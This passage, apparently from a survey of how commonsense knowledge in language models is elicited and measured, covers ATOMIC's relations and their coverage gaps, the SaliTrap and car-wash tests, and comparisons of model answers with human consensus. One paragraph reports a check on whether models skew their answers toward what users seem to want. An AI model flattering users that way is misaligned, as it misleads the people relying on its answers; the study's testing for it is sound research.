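Da and colleagues also looked at which parts of T5 changed. For a block of weights with m rows and n columns, they measured the average change per weight:

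d = (1/mn) Σ |θ_after − θ_before|

Here θ_before and θ_after are a weight's values before and after fine-tuning, and the sum is over all the weights in the block. Most of the change was in the half of the network that generates the answer, especially in the attention layers, which determine how the network combines information from different words. The feed-forward layers, where earlier research suggests that models store what they learned in pretraining, changed little. This fits the interface reading, because the model seems to have learned a new way of answering without much change to its stored knowledge. However, Da and colleagues point out that a small average change can hide important changes to a few weights.

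West and colleagues trained student models by fine-tuning copies of GPT-2 XL on triples generated by GPT-3. Raters judged each model's answers to 1,000 questions from ATOMIC's test set.

| Model | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, without fine-tuning | 45.1% |
| GPT-3, with examples | 73.3% |
| Student, trained on all of GPT-3's triples | 78.4% |
| Student, after moderate filtering | 82.9% |
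| Student, after strict filtering | 87.5% |

The student model trained on all of GPT-3's output, including its mistakes, did better than GPT-3. West and colleagues suggest that training smoothed out some of the mistakes, and that a model trained for one task has an advantage over a general one. GPT-3's answers also came from random sampling, so its score includes some answers to which it assigned lower probability.

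GPT-3's 73.3 percent was therefore not an upper limit on the common sense in its output. But the student's score doesn't measure GPT-3's knowledge either, because the student also learned from its own pretraining. The two best students also benefited from human judgement, through the critic that filtered their training data.

### Recall and recognition in newer models

Calderon and colleagues studied the difference between encoding and recall in 13 models, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test encoding, they gave a model the passage leading up to each fact and had it either complete the sentence or answer a question about the fact. They counted a fact as encoded if the model did well on at least one of these two tasks, and as known only if it did well on all four ordinary questions.

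Frontier models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95 to 98 percent of the facts but failed to recall 25 to 33 percent without written reasoning. When models reasoned before answering, they recalled 40 to 65 percent of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly. Models did worse on reversed questions than on direct ones when they had to produce the answer, but not when they chose it from a list. A model's failure to produce an answer is therefore poor evidence that it would not recognize the answer.

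These are encyclopedic facts, and the method would be difficult to apply to ATOMIC. It needs a single correct answer and a passage that states the fact, and ATOMIC's inferences often have neither.

The role of reasoning is also less clear for common sense. Calderon and colleagues turned reasoning off when they tested encoding, because a model might otherwise work out a fact it had never stored. But a person would also have to work out what might follow an unusual event. If a model gives a good inference only after reasoning, it is safer to claim that it can derive the inference from what it knows than that it had stored the inference.

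Other researchers look for knowledge inside the network. In *Inside-Out* (2025), scores computed from the internal states of three models distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than any score based on their outputs, with an average relative gap of 40 percent. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) cites evidence that a model can rank the correct answer first yet fail to produce it across many attempts.

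It also proposes a test that needs no internal access. The researcher supplies the first token of the right answer, usually a word or part of one, and the model must produce the rest. For comparison, the researcher also tries first tokens of wrong answers that are of the same type and about equally likely. The test would need some adjustment for ATOMIC, since so many motives begin with "to".

Internal evidence can be misleading. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) tested Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, on medical cases written by physicians. A simple classifier that read the model's internal states separated hazardous cases from harmless ones with a score of 98.2 percent, but the model's written answers caught only 45.1 percent of the hazards. The paper describes this 53-point difference as a gap between what the model knows and what it does.

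That overstates the result. The 98.2 percent is the chance that the classifier ranks a random hazardous case above a random harmless one, while the 45.1 percent is a detection rate, so the difference between them has no clear meaning. The internal states must contain information that distinguishes the cases, but the classifier learned from labelled cases how to use it.

### Stating an inference and acting on it

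Models do not always use what they know when it matters. One example is a question that spread online in early 2026, about whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. According to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026), the person who posted it tried Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral, and all four recommended walking. But the car has to be at the car wash, which is the kind of prerequisite that xNeed covers. The same models would very probably have mentioned a car if asked directly what PersonX needs in order to use a car wash.

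*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) introduces SaliTrap, a test of 1,145 problems. Each problem asks for something impossible, such as carrying water with a slotted spoon or buying umbrellas today to prevent yesterday's rain, but includes numbers that make it look like a calculation. A model passes if it points out the impossibility and does not go on to make a plan.

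| Model | Passed, all items | Passed, missing-prerequisite items | Noticed the problem but went ahead, all items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.8% | 30.3% | 13.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 45.5% | 52.8% | 21.7% |
| GLM-5.1 | 27.1% | 24.1% | 44.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 8.8% | 6.2% | 23.8% |

These rates are a poor guide to everyday use, because Wu and colleagues kept the questions that had made a strong model fail. The kinds of failure are more informative. In 44 percent of the items, GLM-5.1 identified the problem but carried on regardless, so ignorance cannot explain those failures.

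When Wu and colleagues removed the original task and asked again, models could often supply the common sense they had failed to apply. The researchers conclude that the failures come from elicitation, not a lack of competence, which seems right for many of them. However, the simpler question also draws attention to the prerequisite, and noticing that it matters without being prompted is part of what people mean by common sense.

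Whether a model answers a commonsense question correctly can depend on the rest of the prompt. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the car wash question correctly in all 100 trials when it received only a short reasoning framework called STAR. When the same framework was part of a longer prompt, the model was right in 0 of 20 trials with one such prompt and 6 of 20 with another. A researcher who tried only one of these three prompts could have concluded either that the model had the relevant knowledge or that it lacked it. The question is also now a poor test for newer models, because many people have discussed the answer online.

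*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists three possible explanations for a similar gap in reasoning about other people's minds. The model may lack the ability, have it but not use it unprompted, or represent the relevant facts without connecting them to its choice of action. Prompting a model to consider what others think improves its behaviour, which favours the second explanation.

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, found signs that models' beliefs are weakly connected to their actions. They had models move through simple grid worlds described in text, and estimated the models' beliefs from their reports and internal states. The models often represented the relevant information more reliably than they acted on it.

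Wu and colleagues found that short additions to the prompt closed much of the gap on SaliTrap without retraining. Questions based on ATOMIC's relations could be used the same way. A researcher could ask a model what PersonX needs before washing a car, then ask in the same conversation how PersonX should get to the car wash, and compare the advice with what the model gives without the first question.

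## What the relations cover and what they leave out

Coverage is the share of a stated body of commonsense knowledge that a set of relations or triples includes. As with recall, researchers can measure it only against a substitute for the full body of knowledge, such as another collection or a large list of concepts. The result depends heavily on which substitute they choose and how they match entries to it.

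A collection may lack an event, such as getting pneumonia, or it may have the event but no relation for something people know about it, such as how long the illness lasts. Missing events matter little for elicitation because a researcher can write any event into a prompt, but missing relations limit what the prompts can test. If every prompt uses one of ATOMIC's relations, none will test a model's knowledge of how long pneumonia lasts.

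### Overlap with other collections

Sap and colleagues checked how much of ATOMIC was already in ConceptNet, an older collection that mostly records facts about words and things. The two use different relations, so the researchers first roughly matched them. For example, they treated ConceptNet's HasSubevent as a possible match for ATOMIC's wants, effects, intents and reactions.

| Kind of ATOMIC triple | Share also in ConceptNet |
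|---|---|
| Wants | 7% |
| Effects | 6% |
| Needs | 6% |
| Intents | 5% |
| Reactions | 2% |
| Attributes | 0% |

ConceptNet contained a quarter of ATOMIC's events, and even for events that appear in both, the two collections mostly record different things. OpenCyc, a public part of the system that Lenat's team built by hand, contained only 0.42 percent of ATOMIC's events.

Finding zero matches for attributes in ConceptNet is not very surprising. The only relation that could match was HasProperty, which records facts, such as ice being cold, rather than impressions, such as a person who calls the police being responsible.

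Two years later, Hwang and colleagues found only 0.1 percent of ATOMIC's triples in ConceptNet. The difference probably arose because they used only the commonsense part of ConceptNet and matched relations more strictly, according to each relation's definition. Before comparing triples, they removed punctuation and common words, reduced the remaining words to their dictionary forms and dropped "PersonX" from the start of each phrase. "PersonX eats breakfast" therefore matched "eat breakfast", but two different phrasings of the same idea still counted as different triples.

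For each pair of collections, they calculated two percentages from the triples that both contain. If S is the source collection and T is the target, then:

precision = |S ∩ T| / |S|  and  recall = |S ∩ T| / |T|

Here |S ∩ T| is the number of shared triples. Precision is the fraction of the source's triples that are shared, and recall is the fraction of the target's.

| Source | Target | Precision | Recall |
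|---|---|---|---|
| ATOMIC | ConceptNet | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| ATOMIC 2020 | ConceptNet | 9.3% | 47.8% |
| ATOMIC 2020 | ATOMIC | 60.2% | 100% |
| ATOMIC 2020 | TransOMCS | 1.4% | 0.4% |
| TransOMCS | ConceptNet | 0.4% | 7.6% |

Triples copied from ConceptNet inflate the 47.8 percent, so TransOMCS better illustrates how hard coverage is to achieve. It has 18 million triples and uses ConceptNet's own relations, but it contains less than 8 percent of ConceptNet's commonsense triples.

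He, Fang and colleagues (2022), in *Acquiring and Modeling Abstract Commonsense Knowledge via Conceptualization*, measured the coverage of events instead. They checked how many concepts the events mention from Probase, a network of 2.7 million concepts gathered automatically from the web. After excluding rare concepts, they found that ATOMIC's events mention 0.34 percent of the rest and the 2020 version's events mention 0.76 percent. These figures are very low partly because Probase includes many narrow concepts, such as "caffeinated beverage". DISCOS, an automatically generated collection, has 25 times as many events as the 2020 version of ATOMIC but mentions only about ten times as many concepts (8 percent), so adding more events is an inefficient way to increase coverage.

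### Thirteen kinds of knowledge

In *Dimensions of Commonsense Knowledge*, Ilievski and colleagues compared relations instead of individual triples. They surveyed 20 sources, including dictionaries and collections of labelled images, and sorted the relations by hand into 13 groups, called dimensions. The table gives the number of triples in thousands. Ilievski and colleagues did not count the 2020 version of ATOMIC, so its column is based on sorting the 23 relations described earlier into the same dimensions.

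| Dimension | Example | ATOMIC | ATOMIC 2020 | ConceptNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal | eating makes you full | 346 | 532 | 71 |
| Desire or goal | people eat to stop feeling hungry | 244 | 415 | 20 |
| Quality | someone who makes food is creative | 143 | 154 | 9 |
| Utility | food is for nourishment | – | 174 | 69 |
| Spatial | food is in the pantry | – | 20 | 28 |
| Part-whole | food consists of ingredients | – | 3 | 19 |
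| Creation | a cook creates food | – | – | 0.3 |
| Comparative | home cooking is healthier than fast food | – | – | – |
| Taxonomic | comfort food is a kind of food | – | – | 244 |
| Similarity | "dish" can mean "food" | – | – | 255 |
| Distinctness | food is not drink | – | – | 22 |
| Lexical | "foodie" comes from "food" | – | – | 704 |
| Other | food has to do with refrigerators | – | – | 1,969 |

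The original ATOMIC has triples in only three of the 13 dimensions. The 2020 version covers three more, but spatial and part-whole triples make up less than 2 percent of it. Its 33,000 isFilledBy triples fit none of the dimensions because they only fill a blank in an event.

The dimensions are also broad. Needs, effects and feelings all count as temporal because they come before or after an event. ATOMIC therefore has more temporal triples than ConceptNet, though it has no relation for how long anything takes.

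ATOMIC loses little by leaving out some of the dimensions. Ilievski and colleagues turned the triples into three-option multiple-choice questions and gave them to RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, without training it on them. It answered 90 percent of the lexical questions correctly but only 46 to 48 percent of those in the three dimensions that ATOMIC covers, where guessing would score 33 percent. ATOMIC's questions may have been harder partly because some of the wrong options, taken from other triples, were also reasonable answers. Even so, a collection of word forms would have told researchers little about what such a model lacked.

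Utility was a more serious omission. When Ilievski and colleagues trained RoBERTa on one dimension at a time, the utility questions raised its score on CommonsenseQA, a general test, from 45.0 to 67.4 percent, more than any other dimension. On Social IQA, a test of social common sense, the temporal questions helped most, raising the score from 47.3 to 62.6 percent. But Social IQA's questions are based on ATOMIC's relations, so a gain from ATOMIC's kind of knowledge was to be expected.

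The 13 dimensions come from relations that already existed, so if all 20 sources neglected some kind of knowledge, it would not show up as a gap. Ilievski and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed the existing kinds were enough. They also suggest that the vague "other" group, which holds more than half of ConceptNet's triples, may contain further dimensions.

### A test against Schank's basic actions

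Schank's theory of basic actions offers another way to assess coverage. In 1972, Roger Schank proposed that about eleven basic actions could express the meaning of any sentence about an event. They include transferring possession (as in giving or stealing), moving from place to place, passing on information and taking something into the body. In *Do Neurons Dream of Primitive Operators?*, Balogh (2026) tested how well these actions describe 2,000 events from ATOMIC.

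Balogh's program first converted ATOMIC's answers into changes between a state before the event and a state after it. "PersonX goes to the store", for instance, became a change of location. The program began with four general operations, such as adding a fact or replacing one value with another, and looked for more specialised ones that would shorten the total description:

total length = L(library) + Σ L(program | library)

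The first term is the length of the list of operations, and the second is the total length of the descriptions of every event using those operations. A specialised operation is worth adding only if it shortens the descriptions by more than it lengthens the list.

Balogh implemented seven of Schank's actions, which could describe only 9.9 percent of the events. The program's own operations described all of them. The most common operations were changes in what someone wants (20 percent), what they feel (18 percent) and what they are like (18 percent). Balogh concludes that Schank's list was incomplete because it neglected the mental and emotional changes that are so common in everyday life.

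I think the result reflects ATOMIC more than everyday life. Balogh's conversion rules turned xWant answers into changes in what someone "wants", xReact answers into what they "feel" and xAttr answers into what they "are". The program then found these same categories again. With needs and intentions, they account for 72 percent of the operations it used. If ATOMIC's workers had answered questions about prices, the program would probably have found an operation for prices.

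The conversion was also crude. It matched patterns in the wording and put 76.9 percent of the changes in a generic class. Only 1.1 percent were classed as changes in what someone knows and 0.8 percent as changes of location, but the generic class may contain more of both, as Balogh partly acknowledges.

The program's operations described every event, but this means little because the four general ones did too. The specialised operations only shortened the average description from 35.7 to 35.0 bits. The operations learned from GLUCOSE, a collection of explanations of short stories, needed 35.7 bits per event on ATOMIC, the same as the four general operations, so what the program had learned from GLUCOSE saved nothing on ATOMIC. This weakens Balogh's argument that the operations are also universal because those learned from GLUCOSE worked on ATOMIC with little loss.

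### Questions that have no relation

Suppose PersonX puts salt in PersonY's coffee, thinking it is sugar. ATOMIC's relations can elicit that PersonX wanted to be helpful and now feels embarrassed, and that PersonY spits out the coffee and wants a new cup. But the relations don't cover the questions below, which people could also easily answer.

| Kind of knowledge | Question | Closest relation |
|---|---|---|
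| Belief | What does PersonY think happened? | oReact |
| Quantity | How much salt would spoil the cup? | none |
| Duration | How long does it take to make another? | none |
| Norms | Does PersonX owe PersonY an apology? | xWant |
| Outside causes | Why was there salt in the sugar jar? | xReason (2020 version) |
| Likelihood | How likely is PersonY to be angry? | oReact |
| Context | What if PersonY were a customer? | none |
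| Chains of events | What happens if PersonY complains? | a new event |

PersonY's beliefs explain the other answers. PersonY will probably laugh at an honest mistake but not at a prank, so the reaction depends on which one PersonY believes it was. A model that answers "angry" may have represented PersonY as suspecting a prank, or it may not have represented PersonY's beliefs at all. No relation in either version of ATOMIC separates these cases, so someone studying false beliefs would need to ask about them directly.

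ATOMIC's relations leave out quantities and durations, which is worrying because models may be weak on them. Kamath and colleagues found that models that learn from image captions are weak at counting and at the order of events. Language models may not share this weakness, but if they do, a high score on ATOMIC's relations would not show it.

Norms appear in ATOMIC only indirectly. The 2020 version records that PersonX cannot adopt a cat because the landlord does not allow pets, which treats the rule as an obstacle to what PersonX wants. Many wrong acts meet no obstacle, such as PersonX reading PersonY's diary. ATOMIC could record that PersonX is nosy and that PersonY feels betrayed, but not that PersonX should have asked first.

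**Outside causes** are missing because the original relations are all about people. Mostafazadeh, Kalyanpur and colleagues (2020) point out in *GLUCOSE* that ATOMIC has no events without a person acting in them and cannot describe effects on places, things or groups. The Causes and xReason relations in the 2020 version of ATOMIC could help, but they have very few triples.

ATOMIC doesn't record **likelihood**, because a triple is either in the collection or not. He and colleagues observe that someone who receives an invitation may plausibly accept or refuse it. ATOMIC can list both responses, but it can't show which is more common or that people refuse some kinds of invitation more often than others.

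ATOMIC also leaves out context. For "PersonX arrives the next day", its motives include going on vacation and attending a reunion, and its effects include having time to relax and meeting friends. Mostafazadeh and colleagues note that each motive goes with only one of these effects, but ATOMIC doesn't record which. A model could therefore be marked correct on both relations after giving going on vacation as the motive and meeting friends as the effect.

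**Chains of events** require the inference in one triple to serve as the event in another. A researcher could make "PersonY complains about the coffee" the next event and continue from there. But Sap and colleagues counted about 309,500 distinct phrases in ATOMIC, of which only 47,400 appear more than once. Most inferences therefore have no triple that continues from them, and a model has to supply the next step. Each new prompt also omits the earlier events, so by the third step the model may have no sign that the salt was a mistake.

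### Explaining a sentence within a story

GLUCOSE fills some of these gaps by having workers explain one sentence of a five-sentence story. In one story, a car turns in front of Gage, who is riding his bike. Gage turns the bike sharply, falls off and skins his knee. For the sentence about turning the bike, workers wrote that the car had caused it, that Gage wanted to be safe, that he was close to the car and that he had a bike.

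Each sentence has ten such questions. Five are about what led to it: an earlier event, an emotion or basic drive, a location, a possession, or some other condition. The other five are about what it led to: another event, an emotion, or a change in location, possession or some other property. Workers could mark a question as not applicable and on average answered 4.5 of the ten.

The workers also rewrote each explanation as a general rule, such as "someone who wants safety moves away from something dangerous." The same worker answered all ten questions about a sentence, so the motive and the effect came from one reading of the story, which avoids the problem with the vacation and the reunion.

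Mostafazadeh and colleagues then searched ATOMIC for GLUCOSE's general rules. They matched leniently, first finding entries with similar main verbs and then keeping any that shared more than half their words with the rule. At most 7.8 percent of the rules about causes had a match, 5.3 percent of those about resulting events, and 1.8 percent of those about resulting emotions. None of the rules about locations or possessions had a match.

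GLUCOSE describes its scheme as including everything ATOMIC's nine relations cover. That is doubtful for xAttr, because people may see Gage as careful even if his carefulness neither caused the turn nor resulted from it. GLUCOSE also has no questions about beliefs, norms or durations. Its main additions are context, physical conditions and causes other than people.

Those additions cost more to collect. Workers received an average of $1.60 per sentence, or about 36 cents per question answered, compared with an estimated six cents for a human-written triple like ATOMIC's. They filled in slots for the subject, verb and object instead of writing freely, which makes their answers easier to compare. On GLUCOSE's test set, BLEU, which counts shared words and phrases, agreed closely with human ratings (a rank correlation of 0.89). But the test set included only questions on which workers had given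 very similar answers, so BLEU would probably do worse on the rest.

GLUCOSE's links between events can also form longer chains. For this reason, *Event Causality Is Key to Computational Story Understanding* (2023) focuses on only two of GLUCOSE's ten questions, the ones about causes and resulting events.

### Keeping the relations but adding the story

Another approach is to keep ATOMIC's relations but give the model more context. *Paragraph-level Commonsense Transformers with Recurrent Memory* (Gabriel, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a story that begins with Ella's high water bill and later has her walking around her property. She was more likely looking for a leak than admiring the view, but COMET might predict the latter because it processes one sentence at a time.

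Having people write inferences for whole stories would have been expensive, so Gabriel and colleagues collected candidates from ATOMIC and COMET and used a language model to keep those that best fitted each story. Even after filtering, people judged only 34 percent of a sample to be relevant. Many inferences that are reasonable for a sentence on its own are evidently not reasonable once the reader knows the whole story.

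Reading the whole story helped PARA-COMET, the model trained on this material, make more relevant inferences than COMET. In a sample of 336 inferences, raters judged 77.4 percent of PARA-COMET's at least plausible, compared with 63.7 percent of COMET's. On excerpts from personal blogs, the figures were 70 and 48 percent. However, reading the whole story did not make the inferences much more consistent with it. An automatic check found that PARA-COMET's inferences contradicted the story in 41 to 47 percent of cases, depending on the version, compared with 46 to 49 percent for COMET.

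Both models are small and long out of date, and a current model can read a whole story without special training. Context is therefore the easiest gap to close in elicitation, because the researcher can add it to the prompt without changing the relations. As with the Reddit stories, the drawback is that the answers show less about what the model assumes without context. Here, mentioning the high water bill almost gives away the answer "to find a leak".

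### From a cold to any disease

He et al. worked on events missing from ATOMIC. The 2020 version records that someone with the flu wants to get hydrated, but not that someone with a cold does. People easily transfer the inference because they know both are respiratory infections. COMET did not transfer such knowledge reliably, and it seemed to associate the cause of chickenpox with chickens.

They solved this by replacing specific things in ATOMIC's events with broader concepts. "PersonX gets a cold" becomes "PersonX gets [disease]", which can be paired with the inference that PersonX wants to see a doctor. A program can apply that inference to any disease in Probase, including ones that no crowdworker mentioned.

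Choosing the right concept is difficult. A hot dog is not a dog, and a cup of tea is, for most purposes, tea rather than a cup. Some inferences also fail for broader concepts. Flu causes coughs and chickenpox causes rashes, but an unspecified disease doesn't typically cause either. He et al. therefore had people judge about 92,000 replacements and 81,000 of the resulting triples, and trained models on these judgements. The final collection has 70,000 abstract events and 2.9 million abstract triples.

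This greatly increases the number of events ATOMIC covers, but all 2.9 million triples still use its nine relations. The triples include what someone with pneumonia might want, but not how long pneumonia usually lasts.

Abstraction could be more useful for testing a model's consistency. A researcher could ask what PersonX wants after getting a cold, the flu, or a disease PersonX has never heard of, each in a separate prompt. If the model mentions a doctor only for the first two, it may have learned these as separate phrases rather than learning something general about being ill.

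### Whether a fixed list is a fair test

One objection to the method is that a fixed list of relations tests only what its designers thought to include. A model that does well on all nine relations can give people's reasons for acting and describe how they feel, but the relations don't test whether it has learned that coffee cools or that PersonX should apologise. The result is therefore too narrow to be called a score for common sense.

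In the method's defense, the answers are free text and often include more than the relation covers. ATOMIC lists "scared of getting caught" as a feeling of someone whose attack has failed, but the phrase also includes a belief about what may happen next. The answer about the landlord who forbids pets similarly includes a norm.

This reply helps only with what a model's answers mention. Raters will also accept "scared" on its own, so a model whose answers never mention beliefs can still get a perfect acceptance rate.

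Adding a relation to a crowdsourced collection means paying people to answer it for thousands of events, while adding one to a prompt takes a sentence and a few examples. *NovaCOMET* (West, Le Bras and colleagues, 2023) went further and had the model write the questions. GPT-3.5 received a short situation and wrote ten questions with answers, or sometimes just the answers. This produced 2.18 million entries with 822,615 different questions for about $400, a fifteenth of what the earlier GPT-3 collection had cost.

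Many of the most common questions were about things the original ATOMIC leaves out, such as the time, the weather, the place and how the people know each other. Others were about what would have happened if the situation had been different. This supports the objection, since a less restricted method turned up knowledge that the fixed list had missed.

However, West and colleagues noticed that the model seemed to produce physical common sense less readily than other kinds. A model that writes its own questions can score well without answering any it finds difficult, whereas a fixed list gives every model the same questions. Many of the common questions were also not very informative, such as "What time is it?", which has no good answer for most everyday events. The variety of questions would also make two models hard to compare, as with the relations that GPT-4.1 chose for GPTKB.

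A longer fixed list avoids these problems, but each added relation needs a meaning that people can agree on as well as a prompt. Mostafazadeh and colleagues began with 18 kinds of question and cut them to the ten that workers could reliably tell apart. For example, they had to merge causing an event with enabling it because workers disagreed so often about the difference. A distinction that seems clear to a researcher may be one that other people can't apply consistently, and in that case a model's failure to apply it is weak evidence that the model lacks commonsense knowledge.

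Nobody seems to have published results for a leading model of 2025 or 2026 on ATOMIC's relations together with new ones for beliefs, norms and durations. A relation for beliefs could use the unfinished sentence "PersonX thinks that". If PersonX put salt in PersonY's coffee by mistake, some people would complete the sentence with "the jar contains sugar" and others with "PersonY will be grateful". Both are beliefs, but only the first explains the mistake. A researcher would have to decide which kind of belief the relation should cover, reword the sentence and test it on people again before using it with a model.

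## How a model's answers compare with those of a population

Researchers have to ask a model and people the same questions to find out whether the model gives the answers people give, and whether it gives them about as often, because an acceptance rate can't show either.

*A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, by Nguyen, Watts and Whiting, compares 35 language models' ratings of 4,407 short statements with existing ratings from 2,046 people. The people, nearly all in the United States, rated the statements on Amazon Mechanical Turk in 2022. Each person rated 50 statements picked at random, so each statement has about 23 human ratings.

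ATOMIC supplied 697 of the statements, or about one in six, with names in place of PersonX and PersonY. One reads "If max accepts the job then max intends to to be employed." Online participants wrote another 630 similar statements by completing short situations, such as that someone who works the night shift will sleep during the day. The rest came from ConceptNet, news reports, campaign emails, aphorisms and people's answers to prompts about particular areas of knowledge. The scores below cover all the statements, so they only partly reflect everyday inferences.

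### Believing something and knowing that others believe it

People and models answered two questions about each statement: whether they agreed with it and whether most other people would. The second question matters because people can rely on shared knowledge when dealing with each other only if they know that others have it.

Nguyen and colleagues turn the answers into three scores for each person or model. Consensus is the share of statements on which the respondent's own opinion matches that of the human majority. Awareness is the share on which the respondent correctly predicts the majority's opinion. The overall score, which they call commonsensicality, is the geometric mean of the two:

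commonsensicality = √(consensus × awareness)

GPT-5 agreed with the majority on 71.9 percent of the statements and predicted the majority's opinion on 79.6 percent, for an overall score of 75.7 percent.

The median participant scored about 79 percent, and 25 of the 35 models scored below that. The best model, Mixtral-8x22B, scored 82.3 percent and outscored 64.5 percent of the participants. Many participants' scores were close together, so small differences in score make a large difference in rank. Claude 3 Opus was four points below the median but outscored only about a third of the participants.

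Bigger models usually did better than smaller ones from the same family. However, Flan-T5-XXL, a small model from 2022, scored 80.4 percent, about the same as the better of two GPT-4 versions. The scores did not correlate significantly with how much users liked the models on LMArena, a website where people compare two chatbots side by side.

All the models except GPT-5 date from June 2024 or earlier, so the rankings are mostly out of date. GPT-5, from August 2025, scored about the same as GPT-4o.

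Most models gave the same answer to both questions about 90 percent of the time, so their two scores were close. GPT-5's scores were almost eight points apart because it often identified what people believe without agreeing with them. Awareness is arguably the better measure of knowledge. A model that recognizes that many people blame colds on wet hair, but rejects that explanation, has the relevant piece of common sense, yet its correct answer lowers its consensus score.

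### Scoring statements instead of respondents

Nguyen and colleagues also scored each statement by how widely people share it. If d is the proportion of people who agree with a statement, then:

consensus = 2 × |d − 0.5|

A statement's consensus is 0 when people split evenly and 1 when they all agree or all disagree with it. Its awareness is the proportion of people who correctly predict the majority opinion, and its overall score is the geometric mean of the two.

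One of the statements is "Experience is imperative to run a country." Of the 22 people who rated it, 19 agreed (86 percent), so its consensus is 2 × (0.864 − 0.5), or 73 percent. Awareness is 95 percent, because 21 of the 22 expected most others to agree. The overall score is √(0.73 × 0.95), or 83 percent.

A model's probability of answering "yes" represents the proportion of an imagined population that would say yes. GPT-3.5 agreed with the statement about experience with a probability of 95 percent, but gave only a 40 percent probability that most people would agree. In the corresponding population, nearly everyone agrees with the statement, but most of them think they are in the minority. The consensus is 90 percent, the awareness is 40 percent and the overall score is 60 percent.

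Nguyen and colleagues then measured how well each model's statement scores correlated with people's. Falcon-180B had the highest correlation, 0.43, while GPT-4o's was only 0.13. To see how well one group of people predicts another group of the same kind, they repeatedly split the human participants into two random halves and correlated the halves' scores. The average correlation was 0.60.

It is not a strict upper limit, however, and it probably makes the models look closer to people than they are. Each half has only 11 or 12 ratings per statement, so chance lowers the correlation from both sides. Falcon-180B's probabilities come straight from the network and have no sampling error, and Nguyen and colleagues compared them with the full human sample. The Spearman-Brown formula estimates how reliable the full sample is from the correlation r between its halves:

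reliability = 2r / (1 + r) = 1.2 / 1.6 = 0.75

A model that matched the population exactly could then reach a correlation of about √0.75, or 0.87, with the full sample. The formula is approximate here because the statement scores are not simple averages, but 0.43 is still far below 0.87.

All 35 models combined explained 36 percent of the variation in people's scores, compared with at most 17 percent for any single model. Different models evidently capture different parts of what people agree on.

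### Objections to the comparison

The yes-or-no format is the easiest part to criticise. Nguyen and colleagues used only the first word of each answer, and GPT-4o's first word did not always match what followed. In one case the model answered "No" to a statement about the nature of truth and then wrote, "I tend to agree with this view." When it explained its reasoning before answering, it sometimes accepted and sometimes rejected the statement that people open a window when they feel hot, though it gave nearly the same reason each time, that the statement is generally but not always true. Its verdict depended on how strictly it read the statement, as human raters' verdicts do.

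Treating the probability a model gives an answer as the proportion of people who would choose it is also questionable, since many models put almost all their probability on one answer. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that the practice has no theoretical basis and is justified by its success in earlier opinion research. They left the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, at its default to test models as people normally use them.

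The models' answers might also have been skewed toward what the user seemed to want. To check, Nguyen and colleagues told three models that they were independent participants in an academic survey and should ignore what the researchers might want to hear. GPT-4o's score rose from 75.2 to 81.3 percent, while GPT-3.5's fell from 76.8 to 63.7. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the original answers probably weren't skewed in this way. But GPT-4o had scored lower than two thirds of the participants, and a few sentences of instructions moved it above the median, so its rank depends on the prompt as well as the model.

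People may have had an advantage, because their own votes helped decide the majority. When Nguyen and colleagues recalculated the scores with each model's vote included, the scores rose by one or two points and the order of the models hardly changed. With the new scores, only one more model, a version of GPT-4, would pass the median participant.

The consensus score also gives a narrow majority the same weight as a unanimous one. Only 12 of 21 people agreed that "Eighty percent of success is showing up." Claude 3 Opus disagreed, which lowered its score as much as rejecting a statement everyone accepts, such as that a ball is round, would have.

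Finally, the participants were English speakers on one website, and people elsewhere may find other things obvious. Nguyen and colleagues reply that the method works for any population and that its scores always describe common sense relative to the people surveyed. The method does need a fair number of participants to show what most people think. Junias and Pacheco (2026), in *LOGICAL-COMMONSENSEQA*, used the same two questions to check a test's answer options with only two annotators, who were too few for that purpose but could still catch a bad option.

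### Comparing free-text answers

Comparing a model's answers with a population's requires free-text answers, because elicitation is about the motives the model produces by itself. A model that agrees Max wants to be employed has only recognised a motive someone else wrote. The basic method comes from *ProtoQA* (2020), which borrowed the format of the American game show *Family Feud*. It collected answers to each question from 100 people, grouped them by meaning and scored models on how well their ranked answers matched the groups. *Every Answer Matters* (Cheng, Boratko and colleagues, 2024) also compared how often people and models gave each kind of answer.

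Applied to ATOMIC's relations, the procedure would be:

1. Ask about 100 people one relation for one event, with one answer each. ATOMIC's own answers won't do, because at most three workers answered each question.
2. Ask the model the same question in the same words many times, starting a new conversation each time.
3. Mix all the answers together and have people group them by meaning without knowing which came from the model.
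4. Compare how the model's answers and people's are spread across the groups.
5. Split the people into random halves, compare the halves in the same way, and average over many splits.

The table shows invented results for why PersonX makes PersonY's coffee, with 50 answers from each half of the people and 50 from the model.

| Reason (invented numbers) | People, first half | People, second half | Model |
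|---|---|---|---|
| To be kind or helpful | 24 | 26 | 43 |
| Already making some | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| It is PersonX's job | 7 | 8 | 3 |
| To please the boss | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| To return a favour | 3 | 3 | 0 |

Overlap is a simple measure of how similar two columns are. It is the sum of the smaller of the two counts for each reason, divided by 50. The two halves overlap by 47 out of 50, or 94 percent. The model overlaps with the first half by 31 out of 50 and with the second by 33, for an average of 64 percent. Raters would probably accept all 50 of the model's answers, yet these are much less like people's answers than the two halves are like each other. Using 50 answers in every column keeps the comparison fair, because small samples differ more by chance.

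Cheng and colleagues use the Kullback-Leibler divergence instead:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log (P(x) / Q(x))

Here P(x) is the proportion of people's answers that fall in group x, and Q(x) is the same proportion for the model's answers. The divergence is 0 when the proportions are identical, and it grows quickly when the model rarely gives an answer that many people give. To avoid dividing by zero, Cheng and colleagues add one imaginary answer to every group. With natural logarithms, the invented model's divergence from the first half of the people is 0.31, and the second half's divergence from the first is 0.01.

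The results depend on how the answers are grouped, and all of these figures could change if "to be kind" and "to be helpful" were separate groups. In Cheng and colleagues' study, two experts independently grouped the same answers and reached an agreement of 0.76, where 1 is perfect, so it would be sensible to repeat the comparison with a second person's groups. Model answers that fit none of the human groups also need a group of their own, because dropping them would hide cases where the model differs from people.

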